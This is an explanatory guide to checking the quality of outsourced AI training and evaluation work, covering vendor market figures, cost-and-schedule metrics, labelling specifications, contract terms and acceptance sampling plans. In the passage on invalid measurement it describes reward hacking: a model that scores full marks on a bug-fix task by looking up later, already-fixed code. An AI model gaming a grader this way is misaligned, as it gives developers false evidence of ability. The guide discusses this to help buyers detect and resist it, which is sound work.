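# Monitoring technical quality in outsourced AI data-labelling and evaluation work

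## What buyers pay for, and why cost and schedule do not show its quality

Companies that develop large AI models pay outside firms for much of the human work of training and testing them. The trade grew out of data labelling, in which a person marks what a picture shows or whether a comment is abusive. It now also includes writing expert answers, building practice tasks for models and testing finished models for dangerous behaviour. Public bodies buy some of the same services to judge models they did not make. The buyer commissions the work and has to judge it. The vendor is the outside firm that supplies the work, and the annotators are the people who label, rank, write or grade on the vendor's behalf.

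A vendor can deliver all the work on time and at the agreed price and still get it wrong. Monitoring technical quality means finding such errors, preferably before the buyer trains a model on the work or cites it as evidence that a model is safe.

### What is for sale

The oldest product buyers pay for is the label, a single judgment about one thing, such as whether a message is a threat or a scan shows a fracture. Buyers also pay for preference rankings, in which an annotator reads two or more answers that a model gave to the same question and picks the best. The developer trains the model on many such choices to make it more likely to give answers people prefer. An item is one unit of delivered work, whether a label, a ranked pair or a written answer. A batch is a set of items that the buyer accepts or rejects together.

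Expert-written answers and rubrics cost more because they need people who know a subject, such as lawyers or doctors. The expert writes either the answer a good model should give or a rubric, which is a list of criteria for grading answers. A rubric for a question about medication might award one point for naming the right drug and another for mentioning the maximum dose.

A reinforcement learning (RL) environment is a simulated workplace where a model attempts tasks and a grader, which may be a program, another model or a rubric, scores each attempt. Training then reinforces whatever the high-scoring attempts had in common. Barber and Denain, writing in a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people at environment startups and AI labs. One of their examples is a copy of Airbnb's website, where the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a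 city for given dates and the grader checks the final answer. Another is a code repository with a bug, where the grader runs the tests. Developers mostly use environments for training, but the same environment can also serve as a benchmark or as a source of worked examples for a model to imitate.

Unlike the rest, red-teaming and evaluations give the buyer a finding about a model. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for ways a model fails or can be misused. An evaluation runs the model through a set of tasks to measure what it can or will do.

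According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese industry report from November, developers who once ordered labels now want tasks, environments and the programs that verify results. These purchases are harder to check, since a faulty verification program can mis-score every attempt a model makes at a task.

### The chain from buyer to annotator

Most public figures on this market come from unnamed sources or leaked documents, and the firms count revenue in different ways. Mercor, an American vendor founded in 2023 as a recruiting business, is the best documented. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026) relayed The Information's account of a financial document that put Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million. About 91% of it came from developers of AI models, and Mercor has to pay roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. The news site Bianet reported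 that Mercor's gross revenue had reached an annual rate of about $2 billion by June, up from $760 million four months earlier. Inc. Russia, relaying TechCrunch, gave gross annual rates of more than $1 billion for Handshake and $500 million for micro1, but put micro1's net revenue at only $150 million to $200 million. The three gross rates add up to about $3.5 billion a year, excluding Scale AI and Surge AI, two other large vendors.

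Investors expect more growth. According to Huxiu, Scale AI's valuation passed $29 billion when Meta bought a stake in 2025. *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd* (Nieva, 2026) reported in July that Mercor was seeking $500 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its value the previous October. It is unclear whether that round has closed. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports it as complete, but TrustList is a business directory, and Huxiu mentioned only talks. China has its own vendors, including UniPat, a firm less than a year old that was reportedly negotiating in September at a valuation of $2.5 billion. *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* (Osawa) reports that Mercor plans to open an Asian office and hopes to attract Chinese model developers as clients.

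The annotators are at the far end of the chain. Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that Mercor's platform had more than 30,000 contractors in February, who earned up to $100 an hour.

The buyer and the vendor see different parts of the work. The buyer sees the finished items and, much later, how a model trained on them behaves. It may not see who made an item, how long it took or what help the annotator had. The vendor can know much of this. For example, Bianet reports that a security breach at Mercor exposed recorded job interviews and screenshots of workers' computers. But the vendor often cannot see how buyers use its product, so it has trouble knowing which flaws matter. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say whether customers trained on an environment directly or used it to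 generate worked examples.

A client's decision can change annotators' working conditions without leaving any mark on the items they deliver. A communications expert who worked through a broker for a leading AI lab spoke to Bianet under a false name because her contract bound her to confidentiality. She said that the rubrics kept changing and team leads rarely answered questions about broken tasks. Then the client sharply cut the time allowed per task, the project withheld pay for anything that ran over, and the workforce tripled. This is one worker's account, so it is little evidence of how common such projects are. A shorter time limit means more items per week, which looks like progress if the buyer tracks only deliveries.

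### Cost and schedule indices

A buyer of labels may track a vendor with nothing grander than a spreadsheet of items received and money spent. The formal version of that spreadsheet is earned value management, a method that the US Department of Defense has used since the 1960s to follow its contractors. It compares three sums of money at a given date:

- planned value, the budget for the work that the schedule calls for by then;
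- earned value, the budget for the work that the contractor has completed by then;
- actual cost, what the completed work has cost.

The cost performance index is earned value divided by actual cost. According to the Department of Defense's *EVM Definitions*, a value above 1 means the work is costing less than budgeted, and a value below 1 means it is over budget. The schedule performance index is earned value divided by planned value, so a value below 1 means the work is behind schedule.

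The method reveals problems that comparing budget with spending misses. *What EVM Is*, a guide from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, gives the example of a contract to lay four miles of railway track in four weeks for $4 million. After three weeks the contractor has spent $2 million, which is $1 million less than planned, but has laid only one mile of track. Earned value is $1 million against a planned value of $3 million, so the cost index is 0.5 and the schedule index is about 0.33. At that rate the job will take twelve weeks and cost $8 million.

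The same arithmetic applies to labels. Suppose a buyer orders 10,000 labels at $3 each, with 1,000 due each week for ten weeks. At the end of week five, the vendor has delivered 5,000 labels and the buyer has paid $15,000. Planned value, earned value and actual cost are all $15,000, so the cost and schedule performance indices both equal 1.

Now suppose that 12% of the labels are wrong. The buyer has 4,400 usable labels, at $15,000 ÷ 4,400 = $3.41 each. If it needs 10,000 good ones and the error rate holds, it must order about 11,364, which raises the bill to roughly $34,100 and extends the schedule past eleven weeks. These figures leave out the cost of finding the 600 bad labels. If a checker charges $1 to examine each label and never makes a mistake, a usable label costs $20,000 ÷ 4,400 = $4.55. If checking costs as much as labelling did, a usable label costs $6.82.

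A fixed price per item makes the cost index even less informative. The buyer's budget and payment per label are both $3, so the index equals 1 whatever the vendor delivers. Apparently for a similar reason, *Earned Value Management Systems* (1998), the Electronic Industries Alliance's industry standard, calls for little cost reporting from fixed-price subcontractors, but they should still supply technical plans and progress reports.

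The standard also describes earned value as "a direct measurement of the quantity of work accomplished" and leaves the control of quality and technical content to "other processes". Twenty years later, *Recommendation 19* (2018), from a US defence advisory body called the Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations, warned that a programme could run ahead of schedule and under cost by these metrics and still deliver something its customer cannot use. The panel had reason to dwell on the method's shortcomings because it wanted to free some software projects from it, but the standard was written without that motive and acknowledges the same limitation.

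Earned value management measures quality only if someone writes it into the definition of "complete". The Congressional Research Service's *Earned Value Management (EVM) as an Oversight Tool for Major Capital Investments* lists functionality as a third thing the method covers, beside cost and schedule. But it also calls functionality "scope of work" and "planned value", and scope means how much of the plan is complete. To include quality, a buyer could, for example, credit the vendor only for labels that pass inspection. At week five earned value would then be 4,400 × $3 = $13,200, and both indices would fall to 0.88. The buyer would still need an inspection to get the 4,400, because the formula can't produce it.

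### Technical performance measures

Engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did, and they responded by tracking the product's own properties as well as spending. The *Technical Performance Measure (TPM) (glossary)* entry in SEBoK, an online reference work on systems engineering, defines a TPM as a measure of how well part of a system satisfies its specified requirements. *Technical Performance Measures* (Oakes, Botta and Bahill, 2005), a set of slides for the defence firm BAE Systems, gives reliability and power as examples.

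Before work starts, the team forecasts the property's value at each stage and sets a tolerance around each forecast. It then measures the property as work proceeds. According to AcqNotes' *Technical Performance Measurement*, a value outside the tolerance calls for management attention and corrective action. For the label order, the buyer might plan for an error rate of 8% in week one, while annotators learn the task, and 3% by week five, with a tolerance of two percentage points. An error rate of 12% in week five would stop the work, even if the cost and schedule indices were both 1.

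Official advice has long been to use earned value and technical performance measures together. GAO's *EVM Process* recommends tying the measures of completed work to technical performance measures, and adds that a realistic plan can budget for expected rework as a separate package. Slides from the NDIA, an American defence industry association, quote a 2009 Department of Defense report to Congress which found that vendors were supplying inaccurate earned value data and that the method was no longer useful enough to serve its purpose. The slides list technical performance measures among that report's findings and recommendations.

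The remedy also applies to AI data work, but measuring an error rate is harder than reading power off a meter because somebody has to know the right answers.

### Why the buyer cannot simply look

The buyer often does not know the correct answers. A developer hires doctors to write medical answers because its own staff cannot, and the same staff cannot easily tell a sound answer from a fluent wrong one. If it hires a second set of doctors to check the first, its staff have the same difficulty judging the checks. A researcher at one young lab asked Barber and Denain how a buyer can make sure that contractors are not just using language models. A founder told them that it is not that hard to find experts, but it is hard to manage them and control quality.

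Errors also take a long time to surface. A bad label is hard to spot in a large training set, and its effect appears months later, if at all, as a model that is slightly worse at something. Huxiu reports that developers now run ablations, in which they train a model with and without a given dataset and compare the results. It also reports that they have blacklisted vendors after finding their data in disorder. By that time the buyer has usually paid, and the people who could explain the errors may be gone. Another of Bianet's interviewees had worked for two years on a team of 30 when they all learned by email that the project was over.

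Safety work adds another problem, because a report of no flaws can result from either a safe model or a weak test. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain dangerous flaw. If a red team that would find such a flaw nine times in ten finds nothing, the chance that the flaw is there drops to about 9%. If a poorer team that would find it only two times in ten finds nothing, the chance drops to about 44%. Both teams truthfully report that they found no flaw, so the buyer cannot tell which result it has bought unless it can estimate how good the search was. A buyer that hopes to release the model also has little reason to be suspicious of good news.

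### Four kinds of quality failure

"Bad data" covers several faults, and a check that catches one can miss another entirely. Random and systematic errors both raise the error rate, which is the share of items in a batch that are wrong under the written specification. A batch with gaps in coverage or invalid measurement can still have an error rate of zero.

Random errors are unrelated to one another, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong box. Having several annotators answer the same question reduces these errors. If three annotators answer a yes-or-no question, each wrong 12% of the time and independently of the others, the majority is wrong only about 4% of the time, but the buyer pays for three answers instead of one.

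Systematic errors all go in the same direction. For example, the instructions for flagging threats might lead annotators to believe that a threat phrased as a joke does not count. If such messages make up 12% of the batch, the error rate is the same 12% as before, but a model trained on these labels learns the rule that joking threats are harmless. A majority vote will not help, because all three annotators read the same instructions. Systematic errors can also arise when a rubric changes halfway through a project, or when many annotators consult the same chatbot without saying so.

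A delivery has a gap in coverage when it lacks items the buyer needed. A batch of 5,000 correct labels may include no messages in Spanish, or none longer than two lines. A set of RL tasks may lack a range of difficulty. Barber and Denain's interviewees want a spread from easy to hard, since a model learns nothing from a task that it always passes or always fails. A red team may try hundreds of attacks that are all variations on one idea. Inspecting the delivered items turns up nothing wrong in any of these cases, so the buyer has to compare the delivery with a list of what it needed.

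A measurement is invalid when the item, the grader or the test captures something other than what the buyer wanted to know. Annotators told to mark "helpful" answers may favour longer ones. A model set to repair a bug may pass whenever the tests succeed. Barber and Denain describe a model that can look up later versions of the same code, where the bug is already fixed, and so score full marks without solving the problem. This is reward hacking, and their interviewees named resistance to it as the most important quality of an environment. Checking more work against the same specification does not expose the fault, because the fault is in the specification.

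## Writing a specification that can be inspected

Before anyone can count the errors in a batch, the buyer has to write down what an error is. An instruction such as "mark harmful answers" is too vague to do this. If one annotator marks an answer that explains how to pick a lock and another lets it through, the buyer has no grounds for rejecting either label.

### Guidelines and the pilot

*Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020) describes how the financial data company Bloomberg prepares annotation work. Its advice comes from a workshop of more than 30 experienced project managers, who rated each practice by importance, so it is informed opinion, not an experimental result. It recommends having one person own the guidelines, to prevent contradictions, and giving examples of ordinary and edge cases for each label. Where two labels might overlap,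 it also suggests including counter-cases, which seem to belong under a label but do not.

A first draft for the harmful-answer order might read:

> Mark an answer "harmful" if any of these rules applies, and record the rule's number.
>
> 1. It gives steps, quantities or code that would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer.
> 2. It encourages suicide or self-harm.
> 3. It threatens an identifiable person. A threat phrased as a joke counts.
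>
> Judge the answer, not the question. A refusal is harmless even if the question was dangerous. A news account of an attack is harmless unless it explains how to repeat the attack. If the rules do not settle the case, choose "unsure" and give the reason in one sentence.

An inspector can compare any label with these rules and say whether it is wrong. The draft will still have gaps, which the buyer can look for by having its own experts label a pilot set. Burleigh (2026), in *Designing a Rigorous Data Annotation Pipeline*, recommends that two subject experts label the same items without seeing each other's answers, then discuss every disagreement until they agree on an answer. Tseng and colleagues also suggest interviewing each person about how they read the guidelines.

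Suppose the two experts label 200 answers and disagree on 30. The interviews show that 18 of these contain medical advice that would injure anyone who followed it, which the draft does not mention. Another 7 are violent scenes in fiction, and 5 are slips. The buyer adds a fourth rule to cover such advice and a sentence on fiction, which together deal with 25 of the 30. Rewording will not prevent the slips, which make up 1.25% of the 400 labels. An error limit of 1% would therefore make little sense if one of these experts did the inspecting, because the expert's own mistakes could account for all the errors it allows. This is a reason to set the acceptance threshold after the pilot, as Tseng and colleagues advise. A buyer with no experts of its own can hire two, as long as the vendor does not employ them.

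Annotators start after the experts have settled the answers. In Burleigh's process, they first label 30 to 50 items and compare their work with the experts'. They then label at least two sets of 50 to 100 items, with a group call after each to discuss common mistakes. Those who reach an agreement level fixed before the project began move on to live work. Two annotators label about 20% of the remaining items, and an expert settles their disagreements. The rest get one label each, perhaps with a 5% spot check. Burleigh acknowledges that the process is slow and costly, and recommends it for benchmarks and subtle judgments. Delivery in batches allows the buyer to find a misunderstanding that remains after training in the first 1,000 labels, before it affects the rest.

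Guidelines also change during a project. Tseng and colleagues distinguish updates, which clarify a rule and leave earlier labels valid, from modifications, which alter a rule and can make earlier labels wrong. Adding an example of a joking threat is an update, but deciding in week four that joking threats no longer count is a modification, and someone must recheck the first three weeks of work. The buyer should pay for the rechecking, since the annotators followed the rule they had. Dated versions of the guidelines show which labels to recheck.

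### Severity classes and a weighted score

The US government's purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), deal with quality in Part 46. Its current text, *FAR Overhaul*, divides failures to meet a contract into three classes. A critical nonconformance is likely to endanger people or prevent a vital mission. A major one is likely to make the product fail or materially reduce its usefulness, and a minor one has little bearing on use. For the harmful-answer order the classes could be:

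- **Critical:** the annotator marks a harmful answer as harmless. A model trained on the label may learn to give such answers.
- **Major:** the annotator marks a harmless answer as harmful, which may teach the model to refuse ordinary requests.
- **Minor:** the verdict is right, but the rule number is wrong or missing.

The regulation attaches no numbers to its classes, so the buyer has to choose them. With illustrative weights of 10, 3 and 1, the score in penalty points per 100 items is:

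100 × (10 × critical + 3 × major + 1 × minor) ÷ items inspected

| | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Items inspected | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Critical errors | 2 | 30 |
| Major errors | 8 | 20 |
| Minor errors | 50 | 10 |
| Raw error rate | 6% | 6% |
| Weighted score | 9.4 | 37.0 |

If the contract allows 15 points, batch A passes and batch B fails, although both contain 60 errors. But with weights of 3, 2 and 1, the scores would be 7.2 and 14.0, and both would pass. The buyer and vendor should therefore agree on the weights before the first delivery, when neither knows which weights would favour it.

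A weighted score can still let serious errors through. A batch of 1,000 items with 14 critical errors and no others scores 14 and passes, so the contract might also cap critical errors at, say, 3 per 1,000. The cap is not enough when harmful answers are rare. If only 3 in 1,000 are harmful, an annotator who marks everything harmless is 99.7% accurate, scores 3 and stays within the cap. Digital Divide Data, a labelling vendor, advises buyers to demand separate thresholds for the classes that matter, because a high overall figure can hide failure on a rare one. In this example, the contract would need to set a minimum share of harmful answers that annotators must find.

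### Contract terms

A specification is of little use if the buyer has no right to check the work against it. The standard federal clause, FAR's *52.246-4 Inspection of Services-Fixed-Price* (1996), gives the government that right at all practicable times and places, and requires the contractor to keep complete records of its own inspections and make them available. The government can have nonconforming work redone at no extra charge, or reduce the price if redoing the work would not cure the defect. A contractor that does not promptly fix the problem may have to pay for someone else to do the work, or lose the contract.

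The clause covers services from cleaning to engineering, so a buyer of labels has to add its own terms. The buyer needs the individual items, each with the time taken, the version of the guidelines and a code for the annotator, which need not reveal the person's name. It also needs the right to draw its own random sample and reject the batch based on the result. Suppose 50 annotators label 20 items each and the batch contains 60 errors. If three annotators made all the errors, the buyer can discard their work and keep the other 940 labels. If the errors are spread evenly across all 50 annotators, the guidelines are the likely cause. If the vendor's own system produces these records, the buyer should verify some of them. Wifcon's *The Surveillance Plan*, a copy of an older federal guide, gives the same caution about performance data that a contractor maintains.

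The contract should also require notice of subcontracting, since a buyer cannot inspect a firm it doesn't know about. Under *FAR Overhaul*, government checks on a subcontractor do not relieve the main contractor of its responsibilities, and a private buyer can include the same rule in its contract. Notice of AI assistance is equally important, because when an annotator asks a chatbot for a first opinion, the buyer might be paying human rates for answers it could have generated itself, even if the labels are good.

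Deadlines matter for the buyer too. *FAR Overhaul* warns that if the government is slow to reject work, the work may legally count as accepted. After acceptance, the buyer's position can be weak. Under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* (2026), if a defect appears after any warranty has expired and no other contractual remedy remains, the contracting officer must ask the contractor for a free repair but cannot use the contract to compel one. Errors in training data may take months to show, so a buyer of labels has good reason to negotiate a warranty that lasts beyond the first training run.

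### The federal surveillance plan

US agencies set out how they will inspect a contractor's work in a quality assurance surveillance plan. *FAR Overhaul* advises them to prepare it together with the statement of work and to list everything that needs monitoring and how they will monitor it. An agency adopts the new text by issuing a formal deviation from the old. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchases for other agencies, did this through *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 46* (Koses, 2025), which took effect in November 2025 and left the standard clauses unchanged. The Department of Defense followed in February 2026. Its contract files must address the need for a plan, except for purchases made through simplified procedures.

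At the centre of GSA's *AAS Quality Assurance Surveillance Plan (QASP) Template* (2022) is a table that gives each task a performance standard, an acceptable quality level, a method of inspection and a frequency. The acceptable quality level is the worst result that still counts as satisfactory, and GSA advises against setting it at perfection except in the rare case that requires it. For the harmful-answer order the table might look like this:

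| Task | Standard | Acceptable quality level | Method | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label answers | Labels follow the current guidelines | At most 15 points per 100 items and 3 critical errors per 1,000; at least 90% of harmful answers found | Buyer's expert relabels a random sample | Every batch |
| Record how each label was made | Annotator code, time, guideline version and AI use on every item | No missing entries | Automatic check of all items | Every batch |
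| Pass on annotators' questions about the rules | Questions reach the buyer within 24 hours | 95% on time | Review of the question log | Weekly |

The size of the random sample depends on how great a risk of a wrong verdict the buyer will accept.

GSA keeps the plan out of the contract, so the government can change how and when it inspects without notice. The contractor still knows the standards and acceptable levels, because they are in the contract's work statement. This suits data work because a vendor that knew which items the buyer would check could take more care over those.

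A filled-in plan can still fail to check quality. GSA's sample row covers a monthly status report, which must meet the contract's requirements and arrive by the fifth business day. The inspector notes only the date, and one day late is acceptable, so a report full of errors would pass if it arrived on time. 18F's *Sample Quality Assurance Surveillance Plan (QASP)*, written for software, is more technical. It requires automated tests to cover at least 90% of the code. Coverage is easy to inspect, but a test can run a line of code without checking that the line does the right thing.

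FAR's *37.604 Quality assurance surveillance plans* allows an agency to write the plan itself or ask bidders to propose one. Bidders may know the work better, but they also have a reason to propose measures they expect to meet.

The federal model is also limited for AI work because *FAR Overhaul* tells agencies that buy commercial services to rely on the contractor for all inspection before delivery. It separately recognises complex items, whose quality is "not wholly visible in the end item" and which need checks while the work is under way. Labelling may count as a commercial service, but its quality is hidden in the same way, since a label copied from a chatbot looks the same as one the annotator thought about. A private buyer would therefore do better to reserve the right to inspect during the work.

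### How pay shapes the work

Tseng and colleagues warn that paying per item may encourage speed, and suggest that a flat rate combined with quality measures may produce better work. The incentive to rush can be strong. Suppose an annotator earns $2 per label. When she works carefully, she labels 15 answers an hour, gets 4% wrong and earns $30. If she hurries, she can double her hourly pay to $60 by labelling 30 answers, but she gets 12% of them wrong.

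Withholding pay for wrong labels hardly changes this. Even if the vendor catches every error, she earns $28.80 if she works carefully and $52.80 if she rushes. To make her earnings equal, the vendor would have to deduct $10 for each wrong label, five times what it pays for a right one. If it checks only one label in ten, the deduction would have to be $100, and few people would accept those terms.

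An hourly wage removes the reward for rushing but encourages slow work, which is one reason a client might impose time limits. A strict limit can bring the rushing back. If a task needs 40 minutes, the limit is 30 and overruns go unpaid, the annotator can submit it unfinished or finish it without pay for the extra time. Bianet's communications expert worked under such a rule. Her work also fell from twenty hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks, and she was not paid for time spent waiting for tasks. Colleagues worried that one poorly rated task would end their contracts. Under that pressure, an annotator might well take tasks outside her field and stop reporting broken ones, although the article does not measure the effect on quality. Neither her account nor the Bloomberg managers' advice shows how much a change in pay alters the error rate.

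There is a good case for making the vendor's payment depend on measured quality. The vendor chooses the annotators, trains them and sets their deadlines, so it can do more about errors than anyone else. It will spend more on preventing them if it has to redo rejected batches at its own cost. *FAR Overhaul* suggests giving each task in a service contract its own value, so that the parties can calculate a fair reduction when a task falls short.

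The objection is that people then work for the score. Suppose an annotator thinks the chance that an answer is harmful is p. With the weights used above, her expected penalty is 10 × p if she marks it harmless and 3 × (1 − p) if she marks it harmful, so she does better to mark it harmful whenever p is above 3/13, or about 23%. A model trained on her labels would learn to refuse many requests that are probably harmless. The buyer may want that much caution, but it should choose it deliberately when setting the penalties. A vendor paid on its score also has a reason to leave out difficult items, which Tseng and colleagues say would skew the data.

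The objection is strongest when the score sets an individual's pay for each item. A sounder arrangement is to pay annotators by the hour, use their scores to decide who needs training, and apply rejection and rework to the vendor's whole batch. The contract would have to state how annotators are paid, or the vendor could pass the penalty on to them. Annotators also must be able to answer "unsure" without losing money.

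### When the specification is wrong

Suppose every label in a batch follows the four rules, the weighted score is zero, the experts agree with one another, and the vendor has earned full payment. Because none of the rules covers fraud, the annotators applied them correctly when they marked as harmless an answer that teaches a swindler how to empty a pensioner's bank account. The batch meets every measure in the contract, but a model trained on it may learn to help swindlers.

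If faulty guidelines cause labelling errors, the buyer pays for the relabelling and the vendor owes nothing. The guide on Wifcon's site tells inspectors to ask first whether the government or the contractor caused a failure. The contractor need not act if the government supplied faulty parts, and the buyer supplies the guidelines in the same way.

*FAR Overhaul* requires federal inspection offices to report defects in the requirements as well as in the work. A buyer of labels can similarly give annotators a way to flag an answer when a rule produces a bad result, and pay them for the time this takes. It can also ask someone who has never read the guidelines to read 50 accepted items and say how the model should treat each one. If that reader objects to the answer about the pensioner, the buyer needs a fifth rule.

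## Inspecting a delivered batch by random sample

An inspector with a written specification can tell whether a label is wrong. Checking every label may cost as much as the labelling did, so a buyer usually inspects part of the batch and infers the quality of the rest. The inference is sound only if every item had the same chance of being picked.

### Estimating the error rate

Suppose a buyer draws 100 labels at random from a large batch and its expert finds 5 wrong. The estimated error rate is 5%, but another 100 labels might have contained 2 errors or 9. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true error rates that fit the result reasonably well. Here it runs from 1.6%, the rate at which a sample of 100 would contain 5 or more errors only 2.5% of the time, to 11.3%, the rate at which it would contain 5 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Statisticians call this an exact interval because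 it uses the probabilities of the counts themselves instead of a bell-curve approximation.

Klie, Haladjian and colleagues at TU Darmstadt and Apple recommend exact intervals for this kind of work in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024). They calculated that inspecting 100 items from a batch of 1,000 with 5% errors gives an estimate of about 5% ± 4 percentage points, which is too imprecise to distinguish a batch with 2% errors from one with 8%. Inspecting 200 narrows the margin to ±2.75 points. They found few published datasets that reported an error rate. Those that did gave no margin of error, and those that used a sample did not justify its size.

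The usual bell-curve formula gives a similar margin in this example, but it is unreliable when the error rate is near zero, as a buyer hopes it will be. If the inspector finds no errors in the sample, the formula gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the whole batch is certain to be free of errors.

A random sample with no errors sets an upper limit on the batch's likely error rate, which a buyer can work out without a computer. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random items are all correct is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3 ÷ n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For a buyer, 100 labels without an error mean that the error rate is probably below 3%, and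 300 mean that it is probably below 1%.

If a strict contract allows no more than 3 critical errors per 1,000 labels, the rule implies that the buyer would have to inspect about 1,000 labels from a large batch and find no critical errors to be confident that the batch meets the limit. Fewer are needed for a batch of exactly 1,000, because each label inspected leaves fewer unknown, but the buyer would still have to inspect about 530.

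### Accepting or rejecting the batch

Often the buyer does not need to know the error rate. It needs to decide whether to take the batch. Acceptance sampling, which the US military first used to check equipment on delivery, answers this with a plan made of two numbers: inspect n items, and accept the batch if at most c of them are wrong. To find n and c, the buyer chooses four other numbers:

- the acceptable error rate, here 2%;
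- the unacceptable error rate, here 5%;
- the producer's risk, which is the chance of rejecting a batch at the acceptable rate, here 5%;
- the consumer's risk, which is the chance of accepting a batch at the unacceptable rate, here 20%.

The producer is the vendor and the consumer is the buyer. The plan must satisfy two inequalities:

P(at most c errors in n items, if 2% of the batch is wrong) ≥ 95%

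P(at most c errors in n items, if 5% of the batch is wrong) ≤ 20%

For a large batch, both probabilities come from the binomial formula in *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a handbook page from NIST, the US standards institute. The chance of exactly d errors is n! ÷ (d! (n − d)!) × p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d), and the buyer adds up these chances for every d from 0 to c.

No simple formula gives n and c, so the buyer has to search for a workable pair. A larger sample contains more errors, which makes rejection more likely whether the batch is good or bad. Each c therefore has a maximum sample size that protects the vendor and a minimum that protects the buyer. With c = 0, the maximum is 2 items and the minimum is 32, so no sample size satisfies both sides. Raising c brings the two limits closer together. With c = 7, the maximum is 200 and the minimum is 204. With c = 8, they are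 236 and 226, so the smallest workable plan is to inspect 226 items and accept the batch if they contain 8 errors or fewer. This plan accepts 96.0% of batches with 2% errors and just under 20% of those with 5%.

If the batch contains only 1,000 items, the sample is a large part of it and the binomial formula overstates the uncertainty. The hypergeometric formula, which accounts for drawing without replacement, gives a smaller plan of 175 items and 6 errors. Klie and colleagues use the same four numbers as one of their two settings, but print inconsistent sample sizes for it. A figure caption gives 425 items for a batch of 1,000, while a table gives 278 and 305 for much larger datasets. All three are larger than the inequalities require, so a buyer should calculate its own plan rather than copy one.

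The consumer's risk is the chance that a bad batch passes inspection, not the share of passing batches that are bad. That share also depends on what the vendor usually delivers. If one batch in ten has 5% errors and the rest have 2%, about 2% of the batches that pass this plan are bad. If nine in ten have 5% errors, about 65% of those that pass are bad. Passing the same inspection is therefore weaker evidence that a batch is good when the vendor is poor.

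The buyer also has to decide what happens after a rejection. If someone inspects the whole rejected batch and corrects every error, the average error rate in the data the buyer keeps has an upper limit. NIST calculates this limit for a plan that inspects 52 items from a batch of 10,000 and accepts the batch if it finds 3 or fewer errors. The limit is 3.7%, reached when the vendor delivers batches with 6% errors. Much worse batches leave fewer errors on average because most of them are rejected and corrected. However, at 6% someone has to inspect an average of 3,836 items per batch.

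If the buyer doesn't require proof of repair, the vendor could resubmit a rejected batch unchanged. Under the 226-item plan, a batch with 5% errors has a 20% chance of passing on the first try, 36% within two tries and 49% within three. The buyer should ask which items the vendor changed.

### Inspecting in stages

Many batches are so good or so bad that a small sample is enough to judge them. In double sampling, the inspector starts with a small sample and draws another only if the result is unclear. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, compares a single and a double plan for a batch of 1,000. Under the single plan, the inspector checks 134 items and accepts the batch if 3 or fewer are wrong. Under the double plan, the inspector first checks 88 items, accepts the batch if at most 1 is wrong and rejects it if 4 or more are. If 2 or 3 are wrong, the inspector checks another 88 and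 accepts the batch if no more than 4 of the 176 are wrong.

Both plans accept about 8% of batches with 5% errors and nearly all of those with 1%. On average, the double plan needs about 106 inspections when the error rate is 1% and 113 when it is 5%. At 3% it needs about 131, which saves hardly any inspections, because half of these batches require a second sample. The buyer must also keep its expert available for a second round, which may not matter for short labels but could for long medical answers.

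Sequential sampling allows a decision after every item. The inspector keeps a running score of how much better the results fit a bad batch than a good one. If a good batch has an error rate of 2% and a bad batch 5%, each wrong label adds 0.916 to the score (the natural logarithm of 5% ÷ 2%), and each correct label subtracts 0.031 (the natural logarithm of 95% ÷ 98% is −0.031). With the same two risks as before, the inspector rejects the batch when the score reaches 2.77 and accepts it when the score falls to −1.56. A batch therefore passes if the first 51 labels are all correct, and fails if 4 of the first 32 are wrong.

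The score for a batch with an error rate between 2% and 5% can stay between the limits for a long time. Klie and colleagues therefore recommend stopping when the sample reaches the size of the single-sample plan, then applying that plan's limit on errors. With such a cap, they found that sequential sampling needed up to 50% fewer inspections than estimating the error rate with a confidence interval. The saving over a single-sample plan is smaller.

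They tested the methods on two public datasets in which other researchers had already counted the errors, simulating 1,000 inspections of each. CoNLL 2003 consists of sentences in which annotators marked names, and 6.4% of the sentences contain a mistake. Almost every simulated inspection of it ended in rejection, and capped sequential sampling needed fewer than 100 sentences on average. IMDB consists of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and 2.0% of the labels are wrong. At limits of 2% and 5%, most inspections ended in acceptance, and capped sequential sampling needed about 155 reviews on average. At stricter limits of 1% and 3%, the true error rate fell between the limits, so the results were a mix of acceptances and rejections, and the average rose to about 460 reviews.

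These simulations show how the methods behave when the inspector is never wrong. Klie and colleagues had not yet tried them in a live annotation project, where inspectors make mistakes and vendors respond to being checked.

### What a 97% acceptance rate means

An operating characteristic curve shows how likely a plan is to accept a batch at each possible error rate. A steep curve separates good batches from bad ones. The table gives points on the curves of two plans, the one worked out above and a much weaker one.

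| True error rate | Inspect 226, accept at 8 errors or fewer | Inspect 20, accept at 3 errors or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96.0% | 99.9% |
| 3% | 76.0% | 99.7% |
| 4% | 44.8% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 20.0% | 98.4% |
| 6% | 7.1% | 97.1% |
| 8% | 0.5% | 92.9% |

A buyer that inspects 20 items and allows up to 3 errors will accept a batch with an 8% error rate about 93% of the time. With the larger inspection, the buyer would reject nearly all such batches.

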